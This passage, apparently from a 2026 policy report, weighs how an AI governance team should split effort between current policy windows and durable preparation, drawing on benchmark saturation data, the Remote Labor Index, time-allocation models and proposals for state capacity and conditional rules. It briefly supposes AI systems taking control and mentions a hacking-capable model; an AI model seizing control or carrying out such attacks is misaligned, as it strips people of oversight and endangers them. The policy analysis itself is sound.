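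Scientific research also carried over to the new virus. In 2017 Barney Graham of the US National Institutes of Health, Jason McLellan and their colleagues showed that changing two amino acids in the MERS virus's spike protein held it in the shape that a vaccine needs. When Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, researchers could make the same change to its spike. The institutes and Moderna settled their vaccine's design on January 13, and the first volunteer received it 63 days later. The vaccine also relied on a method that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman discovered in 2005 to stop the immune system from reacting too strongly to synthetic RNA.

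This research stayed useful because it provided a method for a whole family of viruses, but people remember it because it succeeded. By 2016, another team, in Texas, had made a vaccine against SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but could not find the money to test it in people because few funders were still interested in SARS. The science was still valid, and the team later used the same approach for a COVID-19 vaccine, which India authorised in December 2021, a year after the first vaccines reached the public elsewhere.

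South Korea's preparations were more practical. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, it added isolation beds and organised public and private laboratories so that they could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used both to find and isolate early COVID-19 cases. Britain had to build mass testing from nothing. The two countries differ in many other ways, but South Korea's laboratories were clearly still useful five years later, against a disease that did not exist when the country prepared them.

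### Tests that models outgrow

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. It stops being useful for this when the best models all score about the same, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. They rated saturation as high for the 29 benchmarks where the result was below about 0.6.

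A benchmark's age made little difference to how saturated it was. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Sarma and colleagues also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice, though. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with 1,000 questions as if it had about 32 (the square root), to keep very large tests from dominating. If the top models score around 90% on such a test, a gap of 4.5 percentage points between them counts as high saturation, even though the gap is more than three times its uncertainty by the usual formula. When they tried other settings, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but most moved to a different category. Many benchmarks do stop being useful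 within two years, but the study can't establish exactly how many.

Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

A saturated test, on which most models score near the maximum, can still be useful in law. If a company's duties begin when its model passes the test, a high score shows that those duties apply. But the test no longer helps regulators choose which of ten models to inspect first, because the scores are too similar.

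The Remote Labor Index shows that some parts of a test can become outdated faster than others. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, built the index with Scale Labs from 240 real freelance projects, including floor plans, animations and jewellery designs. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

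The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. It reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and 41.3% on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A policy brief based on the index in October 2025 would have said that AI could do one freelance project in 40, a figure that was too low by a factor of 16 a year later. A rule written at the same time, with duties that began at a score of 10%, would have taken effect within about eight months, even though 10% was then four times the best score. The index's 240 projects have lasted better, since they still distinguish Fable 5.2 from two other recent models, which scored about 21%. The method of comparing AI with paid human work could last longer still if somebody keeps adding projects.

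The index's current projects may soon stop being a useful measure of progress. The odds of success (successes for every failure) have doubled about every two and a half months, at nearly the same pace before and after mid-2026. Another six or seven months at that pace would take the score past 80%, and the index would have been useful for less than two years. But some of the rise came from better test conditions, which may not keep improving. The Center for AI Safety gave its newer entrants desktop software and a second AI to criticise their drafts.

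To make the index cheaper to run, the Center also built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models, whose work human judges had accepted 3.3% of the time. On the next two models, the automated judge accepted about 18% and 19% of projects, while human judges accepted 6% and 8%. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A regulator could use a judge like this to follow progress, but not to decide whether a model has crossed a legal threshold.

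### A ranking by durability

The table ranks preparatory work by how long it stays valid without maintenance, from shortest to longest. The ranges are estimates, and the last column gives the basis for each.

| Kind of work | Likely shelf life | What tends to end it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical thresholds | Under 2 years | Models pass them | Evidence: records of training compute and the Remote Labor Index |
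| Tests | 1 to 3 years | The best models score alike | Evidence: the study of 60 benchmarks, with an uncertain count |
| Emergency plans | 2 to 4 years | The emergency is of another kind, or staff forget the plan | Mostly judgement, with one well-documented British case |
| Trained people | 3 to 5 years in a post | They change jobs | Judgement |
| Draft bills | 3 to 6 years | Definitions date and sponsors leave | Mostly judgement, with cases of bills that succeeded |
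| Legal powers | Decades | Courts narrow them, or ministers prefer a new law | Evidence: close referendums and several statutes |
| Institutions | Decades under a statute, a few years under an executive order | They lose money or political support | Mostly judgement, with cases that favour survivors |

The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly secure, but the evidence is consistent with any order of emergency plans, trained people and draft bills in the middle. The estimate for trained people is the weakest because it rests only on how often officials change jobs, and someone who leaves a ministry for a think tank may still advise the ministry.

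How long an institution lasts depends on how a government creates it. Britain's embryo authority was created by statute and has lasted 35 years. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was created under an executive order. The next administration dismissed its members in January 2025, less than three years after the board began and in the middle of an investigation. An institution with a secure budget also has an advantage over everything else in the table, because its staff can revise the thresholds, tests and plans.

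Most products combine several rows. A draft bill that contains a figure for training compute will need revision as soon as that figure is outdated, even if every other clause is still sound, unless the bill lets an agency update the figure. Similarly, a team can keep a plan current by putting names, phone numbers and model scores in an annex that someone checks every few months.

### What upkeep costs

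Large exercises take a lot of staff time. If all 950 participants in Exercise Cygnus had attended for three days, they would have spent about 13 working years on it between them, not counting preparation. Hallett accepts that exercises are costly and can distract ministers from urgent matters, but still recommends a national one at least every three years. She also wants the government to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six.

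Whether exercises make a plan last longer depends on how people act on the findings. British exercises from 2003 to 2016 repeatedly found the same gaps in testing, contact tracing and hospital capacity, and the government left most of them open. Hallett concludes that the country would have been far better prepared if it had acted on the lessons. This is plausible, but none of the exercises rehearsed mass testing or a lockdown. Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping it early.

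Scheduled revision takes fewer resources. Hallett recommends a full reassessment of the national emergency strategy at least every three years. She also agrees with Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, who told the inquiry that critical documents should carry an expiry date. Either measure would have forced someone to review the 2011 plan well before 2020.

Three years is probably too long to wait before revising work on AI. If AI briefs went out of date as fast as medical reviews did, nearly a third would do so before a three-year revision. If half of them lasted less than two years, about two-thirds would. It makes more sense to revise AI work when something relevant happens, such as a model passing a test that a plan mentions, and to keep a yearly check as a backstop. The researchers who studied medical reviews similarly thought that watching for important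 new trials was more promising than a fixed timetable. They surveyed 19 organisations that produce or pay for such reviews, and 68% had no formal policy for updating them.

The time a five-person team spends maintaining its plans and drafts depends mainly on how many it keeps. If each one needs two days of checking every quarter and two weeks of revision a year, that adds up to 18 working days a year. Maintaining two would take about 3% of the team's time, and maintaining twenty would take about a third. These figures are illustrative, but a team that can't spare 18 days a year for a plan should expect it to go out of date within a few years.

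### Is planning worth more than the plan?

Dwight Eisenhower liked to say that plans are worthless but planning is everything. On this view, it hardly matters how long a plan stays valid, because the benefit of planning is learning how a problem works and whom to call. Christopher Wormald, who ran Britain's health department during the pandemic, told the inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans, period" and now puts flexible capabilities first. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

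Britain's preparations for leaving the European Union offer some evidence that preparatory work can help in an emergency it wasn't meant for. Two ministers who had worked on them told the COVID-19 inquiry that this work had left the country readier for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to the pandemic response. It also understood its supply chains better and had larger stocks of medicine. The ministers were defending their own work, and the same preparations had delayed pandemic planning, but the extra staff and supplies still proved useful.

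But what people learn from planning also gets lost, because they forget and change jobs. In Exercise Cygnus, officials relied on what they remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the written plans. That worked only while the people who remembered were still there. The draft influenza bill, by contrast, could help officials who had never seen it. The government had no written preparation for a lockdown, so it had to improvise. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.

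Eisenhower's remark therefore fits emergency plans much better than it fits draft bills or legal powers. Even for emergencies, the most useful document may be a list of options. A senior Treasury official told the inquiry that the department could not have written a detailed economic plan for every possible crisis. Hallett agreed that a prescriptive plan would have had limited use, but thought the Treasury could have set out the main measures available for different kinds of pandemic.

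A team preparing for automated AI research could do the same by writing a page each on inspecting a data centre, halting a training run and securing a model against theft. Each page would state who has the authority, how long the step would take and what it would disrupt. If officials from the responsible agencies helped to write the pages, they would learn from the planning, and their successors could still read them.

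## How can a split be calculated?

To divide its time, a team has to combine estimates of when a capability will arrive, whether a law can pass, and how long preparatory work will stay valid. The published models that come closest are by people who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. These models compare early work with late work, or work that assumes AI will arrive soon with work that assumes it will arrive later. None of them compares work on today's policy windows with preparatory work, but the same methods can be used for that comparison.

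### What to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described five ways the value of work depends on when people do it. Only one, which he calls nearsightedness, is a reason to wait. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that the danger came from another kind, that policy mattered more, or that industry would have done the work anyway.

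The other four are reasons to start early:

- Course setting means working out what to do. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement is anything that makes a person or organisation permanently more capable at little upkeep, such as training or political influence.
- Growth is work that brings in more money or people. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
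- Serial depth applies to tasks whose stages have to follow one another, like the storeys of a building, so that extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should set a course, improve themselves and grow first, and leave most specific research for later decades. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. He gave no data for either estimate.

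For a five-person policy team, training a second technical drafter is self-improvement, and finding out which agencies already have authority over AI developers is course setting. A detailed plan for halting a training run is specific work, which Ord would have left until later. But he was writing when surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI, so he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years off. His own median, 2038, is now about 12 years away. The team has less time to benefit from growth and less reason to expect a much clearer view later, so some of the specific work is already due.

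### Work for an early arrival against work for a late one

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, quantified part of this problem by comparing safety research for two cases. In the "soon" case (S), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (by 2035). In the "later" case (L), it arrives in 20 to 70 years.

In his model, the value of a little extra work on a case is the probability that the case is the real one, p, times the chance that the extra work solves the problem. To estimate that chance, he assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is. It might take ten years of one person's work, or a thousand, or a hundred thousand. If each of these is about equally likely, every doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of success. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the effort, and one extra unit adds an amount proportional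 to 1/r, where r is all the work that anyone will do on the problem before the deadline. He multiplied this by n, the relevance of work done now, to allow for nearsightedness. The value of extra work is then p × n / r, and the two cases compare like this:

value(S) / value(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios and one more that he needed for another model.

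| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of each case | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work before the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so extra work for an early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work for a late one, even though his colleagues thought an early arrival much less likely. The later problem would eventually get ten times as much attention, so one more person would make less difference to it.

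This calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes instead that total work on each problem grows exponentially and that today's contribution grows with it. If people have done h units of work so far, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/h, and the total stays higher by that fraction until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline falls. The ratio is therefore p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. Under this model, work for a late arrival is worth about one and a half times as much as work for an early one.

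The two models use the same probabilities but give different results because they make different assumptions about what happens to a contribution. In the direct model, a unit of work for the later case adds little to everything that others will do over 70 years. In the growth model, it joins a small field and multiplies. Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. A memo on one clause of a bill fits the direct model more closely, while a fellowship whose trainees go on to train others fits the growth model more closely.

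The inputs were a few colleagues' guesses in 2015, and only the probability estimates followed any discussion. Using the lowest estimate offered for every input in the direct model gives a result of 0.12, while using the highest gives 153. Probably nobody held either set of views, but Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

The probability ratio has also changed a lot. His deadline of 2035 is now nine years away, and on Ord's current forecast the chance of arrival by then is not far below half, so the ratio would be close to 1. Any ratio above one-third makes the growth model favour the early case too. With a ratio of 1 and the other medians unchanged, the direct model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3. The other medians are also out of date, but unless they have moved a long way, both models now favour the early case.

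Both results depend heavily on logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges in his paper's appendix. In a separate essay, he argued that such returns should be common in any area with many unrelated problems of widely varying difficulty, and mentioned lobbying for a range of related policy changes as a possible example. He tried the idea on 100 imaginary problems, each 5% harder than the last, with people working on all of them at once. Extra effort after 1,000 units was about a quarter as productive as after 200, fairly close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would give. He expects the logarithmic rule to fail near the beginning and end of work in a field.

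Logarithmic returns describe a team's year of work, with its dozens of memos, meetings and clauses, better than they describe a campaign to win a single vote. The 2013 amendment on background checks for gun buyers fell six votes short in the Senate, so all the effort behind it produced no law. Enough extra effort to win those six votes would have produced the whole benefit.

### How much each timeline offers to work on

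Cotton-Barratt's direct model multiplies the probability of a timeline by the amount that extra work would achieve if that timeline is correct. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second quantity *leverage*. The distinction is useful because people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about where to work. As Sarma and colleagues point out, telling an official that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't tell them whether they could change that chance.

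People who think early arrival has more leverage usually say that fewer others will have worked on the problem by then and that the danger will be greater. They also point out that later work can't help if the capability arrives early. Suppose a capability will arrive in either 2030 or 2034, with equal probability. If a team splits its time evenly between the two cases until 2030 and the capability doesn't arrive then, it will have four more years to spend entirely on the 2034 case. To give both cases the same total effort, it would have to spend all its time until 2030 on the earlier one.

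Forethought replies that later arrival also has advantages. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The community that works on these risks has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that pace, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and it would understand the problem better. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to notice the danger, so each contribution might matter less.

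The note's main addition is an estimate of what a success would be worth. Preventing AI from taking control achieves more if the world would also handle its other problems well, such as war and attempts by a small group to seize power. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, each estimated the probability of avoiding several such failures in each scenario and multiplied the probabilities. Both found that the future was worth most if automation came in 2035. It was worth about 30% more than if automation came in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and about 50% more on MacAskill's. They rated 2045 lower mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

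Leaving aside how likely each timeline is, a person should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by at least 30% to 50% more on that timeline than on the 2035 one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects can't absorb billions of dollars in a year or two. For work on other problems, such as preventing a coup by people who control advanced AI, Forethought tentatively favours 2045, because the world is more likely to have avoided an AI takeover on that timeline.

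These estimates are fragile. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 given in the note. Correcting this cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%. The two also say that doing the exercise on a different day could easily have put 2027 first. Their total values differ by a factor of three to five, depending on the scenario, so their ratios may be similar partly because they discussed the problem together. When the note appeared, a policy team had almost two years to prepare for automation by the end of 2027. It now has about one, so a bill or training programme that takes eighteen months no longer has any leverage in that scenario.

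### Hedging against early arrival without betting on it

Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought distinguishes a hedge from a bet. A hedge gives early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. A bet assumes early arrival and neglects other possibilities. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may focus too much on early arrival, though he admits that nobody knows the full range of their projects. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that the same community was doing too little for early arrival, partly because people hate to spend years on something that later looks foolish. They were writing about a decade apart, so they may both have been right at the time.

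Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to go from first outline to a noticeable effect on the world. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives first at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. If it was more than a quarter better than the next best project before this discount, it is still the better choice, provided the deadline doesn't reduce the other project's value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

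The discount depends on whose forecast a team uses. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave a 63% chance that AI would match top human experts by January 2033. A project due to produce results then would keep only 37% of its value. Ord also mentions an adjustment that can be larger than this discount. AI governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today relative to slow projects.

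Policy teams can use this arithmetic on their own slow projects, such as training inspectors or setting up an agency. But it assumes that the project is worthless if AI arrives first and worth the same on every later date. A half-trained inspectorate may still be useful in an emergency, and a book about AI governance may be badly out of date after ten years.

### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes a much more detailed model, in which a single funder decides each year how much to spend on AI safety and how much to save at interest. Spending adds, with diminishing returns, to a stock of research or a stock of influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Both stocks decay over time. The chance that things go well depends on the size of the two stocks when AGI arrives. The model calculates the spending schedule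 that gives the highest chance of success across all possible arrival dates.

The table gives their approximate results for average spending per year from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The community was spending at most 3% a year at the time, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that it should spend faster. In the bottom row, a harder problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far away, because success in the model follows an S-shaped curve. The first efforts achieve little, the middle ones a lot, and the last ones little again. A funder with a hard problem and plenty of time does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

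Influence decays quickly in this model. Cook guessed that it loses half its value in 2.8 years, as companies rise and fall, while his decay rate for research implies a half-life of about 23 years. He also assumed that a dollar bought 40% less influence in 2022 than in 2015 because more groups were competing for it. Ord had counted political influence among the lasting resources that a person should acquire early. If Cook is right, a team that builds relationships in Congress in 2027 for use in 2035 would have to keep spending money to maintain them. Neither Cook nor Ord has measured how fast influence fades, and influence over an AI company may well fade faster than a relationship with a committee lawyer.

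Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a clear signal that AGI is about to arrive. If the funder could then spend 10% of its remaining money over six months, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. If it could spend 20% over a year, the measure rose by 56%. This supports keeping something in reserve, though the model assumes that the funder recognises the alarm and knows exactly how long is left, which no real funder would. Somewhat surprisingly, the alarm also made it best to spend faster beforehand.

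These results are less precise than they look. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". His estimate of the community's money included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within three weeks of publication. Halving the starting money lowers the model's measure of success by 31%. The model also assumes that spending can't change when AGI arrives, which leaves out one of the main effects governance might have.

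The best schedule was usually only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest each year, a finding that is probably more reliable than the spending rates. When Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, well below most of the rates in the table. A funder that doesn't know its inputs loses little by choosing a moderate rate.

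### A worked split

A similar calculation can divide a team's time between work on today's policy windows and preparation for future capabilities. The inputs below are invented to show the method.

Suppose the need for a piece of preparatory work arises after 1 year, 3.5 years or 10 years, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose also that the work has a half-life of H years, so the probability that it is still valid halves every H years and is 0.5^(t/H) after t years. The half-life might be two years for a brief on current models and eight years for a study of agencies' legal powers.

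| Years until the need arises | Probability | Chance still valid, two-year half-life | Chance still valid, eight-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Weighted average | | 0.246 | 0.615 |

The probability b that work is valid when someone needs it is about a quarter for the short-lived work and about three-fifths for the durable work.

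For window work, let a be the chance that a window opens in which the team's effort matters, and set it at 0.30. Assume for now that success is worth the same in either kind of work. If the team gives a share x of its time to window work and the rest to preparation, and returns are logarithmic, the value of the split is

a × ln(x) + b × ln(1 − x)

Moving a little time into window work gains a/x and loses b/(1 − x). The best split is where these are equal, because at any other point the team could gain by moving time one way or the other. Solving for x gives

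x = a / (a + b)

The share of effort for window work, x, is 0.30/0.546, or 55%, if preparation is short-lived, and 0.30/0.915, or 33%, if it is durable. A team of five would put nearly three people on window work in the first case and between one and two in the second. The chance that a bill's window opens is the same in both cases, so a team can't choose its share from the bill alone.

### Changing the inputs

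The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the row that combines two.

| Assumption | Window share, short-lived preparation | Window share, durable preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 55% | 33% |
| Chance of a useful window is 0.15 | 38% | 20% |
| Chance of a useful window is 0.60 | 71% | 49% |
| Successful preparation is worth three times as much | 29% | 14% |
| Need comes earlier (probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 40% | 28% |
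| Need comes later (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) | 74% | 38% |
| Preparation takes 18 months to finish | 63% | 38% |
| Need comes earlier and preparation takes 18 months | 65% | 46% |
| Returns follow a square root instead of a logarithm | 60% | 19% |

The calculated share ranges from 29% to 74% with short-lived preparation and from 14% to 49% with durable preparation, so the method is too imprecise to choose between 45% and 50%.

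Shorter timelines can favour either preparation or window work, depending on how long preparation takes. With the original inputs, an earlier need favours preparation, because the work is fresher when somebody uses it. But if preparation takes 18 months, it is useless in the one-year case, and an earlier need favours window work. So two people who both expect a dangerous capability soon can draw opposite conclusions if one has a two-month plan in mind and the other a two-year training programme.

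The half-life may also be the wrong way to measure ageing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, distinguishes risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress. Preparatory work can likewise age with time, as officials change jobs, or with progress, as AI improves and technical briefs go out of date. If a brief aged only with AI's progress and was needed at a certain capability level, it would be equally outdated by then whether AI took two years or ten to get there. Timelines would then matter only for whether the team finished in time.

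The more slowly returns diminish, the more lopsided the split should be. If returns follow a square root, extra hours on the better option lose their value more slowly, so more of them should go there. If returns didn't diminish at all, the team should do only the kind of work with the higher expected value.

Under logarithmic returns, a moderately wrong split does little harm. When the best share for window work is 33%, a team that splits its time evenly loses as much as if it had given up about 6% of its staff time. When the best share is 55%, the loss from an even split is equivalent to less than 1% of staff time. Extreme splits lead to much larger losses. A team that puts 90% into window work when it should put in 33% loses as much as if it had given up 61% of its time. Part of this loss comes from the logarithm, which makes zero effort infinitely bad.

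That penalty is realistic only if nobody else is doing the neglected work. When other groups exist, the formula gives the best share for the whole field. Suppose 60 people elsewhere do window work and 30 do preparation. A team of five brings the field to 95 people, of whom 52 should do window work if preparation is short-lived, or 31 if it is durable. Other groups already supply 60, so all five should prepare. If instead 30 people elsewhere did window work and 60 did preparation, all five should do window work if preparation is short-lived, but only about one should if it is durable.

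### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission from this calculation is that a team can move people when a window opens. Suppose 0.30 is the chance that a window opens this year, and the team can see it happen and respond immediately. Everyone prepares until a year when a window opens. In that year, a rises from 0.30 to 1, and the best share for window work becomes 1/(1 + b), which is 80% with short-lived preparation and 62% with durable preparation. Over many years, window work averages 24% and 19% of the team's time, respectively, compared with the fixed shares of 55% and 33%. With these inputs, being able to move people is worth as much as having about 40% more staff time with short-lived preparation, or a third more with durable preparation.

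Those gains are an upper limit, because effort doesn't transfer so easily. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI now, wait for better AI, or run a small pilot. If the firm waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about how to use AI. A pilot costs something, but it builds the skills the firm would need if it adopted AI later. A policy team that ignores Congress until a window opens is like the firm that only waits, since committee staff are unlikely to take drafting advice from people they have never met. Having one person follow the committee in quiet months is the equivalent of a pilot.

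The formula also treats the two kinds of work as separate, although each can help the other. Suppose every five hours on a bill also produce one hour's worth of preparation, because the team tests its definitions and keeps the text. The best share for window work then rises from 55% to 69% with short-lived preparation, and from 33% to 41% with durable preparation. If instead only preparation helps the bill, because a finished plan supplies clauses for it, the original shares fall to 44% and 16%. A team that doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether to raise or lower the share the formula gives.

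Finally, a proposal that fails in this window may pass in a later one. Freitas-Groff found that many state referendum proposals that narrowly failed passed at a later attempt. If a comparable AI law has an even chance of passing later but still in time, winning now is worth only half as much. Halving a to 0.15 lowers the best share for window work to 38% or 20%. The discount should be much smaller if the dangerous capability is near, because a second attempt would probably come too late.

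## Which work is useful whether capabilities arrive early or late?

The calculated share of effort for current policy windows ranged from 14% to 74%, mostly because of inputs that nobody can estimate well. A team can avoid part of this problem by choosing work that is useful on any timeline. Lawmakers could use a current window to strengthen the government's abilities, pass a rule that takes effect only if a stated event occurs, or pass a rule that is easy to revise.

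### Capacity now, restrictions later

In *Radical Optionality*, their April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock make the case for building state capacity first. They start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
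- A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
- Building institutions that can provide it takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now but put nearly any amount of money, and as much work and political capital as needed, into being able to regulate well later.

Winter and Bullock first propose that companies publish what is safe to publish and send more sensitive details to a federal agency. President Biden's administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, and they estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Next, auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. The Illinois law requires auditors to check only whether the company follows its plan. A federal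 law would also protect any employee who reports a serious danger to the right agency, even if the employer has broken no law. California's SB 53 protects only certain staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks.

Other measures would strengthen the government itself. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, into law and fund it properly. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times as much money. They also want the government to hire more experts than current rules require and sign up a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. The government would also write security standards to protect models from theft, and could require companies to meet them to win federal contracts. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use those to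 entrench itself.

Most of this would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2045. Sarma and colleagues count similar measures (technical expertise, the ability to test models, ways to track trends, and international forums) among the investments worth making regardless of timing. They reason that such investments don't depend on a particular technical design.

The summer of 2026 showed what can happen without this capacity. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the Trump administration responded to Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of hacking. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for companies to share models before release. Less than two weeks later the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and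 Phillips-Robins argue that officials who lack expertise and agreed procedures will either crack down or find that they can do nothing. They already favoured more capacity, but it is hard to see how careful testing could have led to three policies in a month.

The episode is also a partial answer to the worry that a more capable regulator will regulate too much. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and would rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. But an agency with few staff and no standards can still ban a model, and is more likely to ban the wrong one.

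Their argument about spending is weaker. They say that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth paying for, because the other 5% could improve the most important invention in history. That reasoning would justify nearly every measure on the list, and many that aren't on it, so it doesn't help anyone choose. Even a group with plenty of money has limited political capital. A team of five that can ask a senator for one thing this year needs to know whether to ask for the whistleblower law or CAISI's budget.

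### Can the rules themselves wait?

Capacity may also change little if companies have no duty to act on what the government learns. The Environmental Protection Agency had chemists and lawyers for forty years under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but it restricted few existing chemicals because the law made it hard to act. An AI agency could likewise know why a model is dangerous and have no clear power to stop its release. It might not even learn of the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a company that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model may hesitate to tell the government if no law requires it, particularly after the bans in June. The reporting duties in *Radical Optionality* would help with that, but they would only require companies to inform the government, not to make anything safer.

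Timing is a harder problem for Winter and Bullock. They warn that if governments start to build capacity only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response. The same is true of writing the rules that this capacity would support. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, by their count, and the EU's AI Act took more than three years. If clear evidence of a danger appears one year before the harm, Congress will not have passed a law in time, even if an expert agency understands the danger well.

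How much early preparation matters depends on the danger. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, a few weeks' notice may have been enough for software companies to fix the flaws that Mythos could find. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens take far longer. Some decisions can't be undone, such as releasing a model that anyone can download or selling advanced chips abroad. Sarma and colleagues add that if human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is available.

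Winter and Bullock accept that binding rules may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. They leave it to the authorities at the time to recognise that moment and act. But keeping that option open is useful only if the authorities can use it in time, and passing a new law would require a second policy window at short notice.

### Rules that start on a condition

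A conditional rule would remove the need for that second window, because lawmakers would decide now what should happen when AI reaches a certain level of capability. The rule needs to specify what to measure, what level triggers it, who judges whether AI has reached that level, and what duty then begins. For example, Congress could pass a law in 2027 requiring a company to admit resident inspectors within 60 days once its AI agents complete half of a fixed set of research tasks without help. The company would have no duty under the law until its agents reached that level, whether that happened in 2028 or 2045.

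People who disagree about timelines could vote for the same bill if it takes effect only when AI reaches a set capability, since someone who thinks that capability is decades away expects the bill to impose no burden until then. They would still fight over which tasks AI must complete to trigger it. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so a trigger based on such tasks would be within reach, while one based on month-long projects might be years away.

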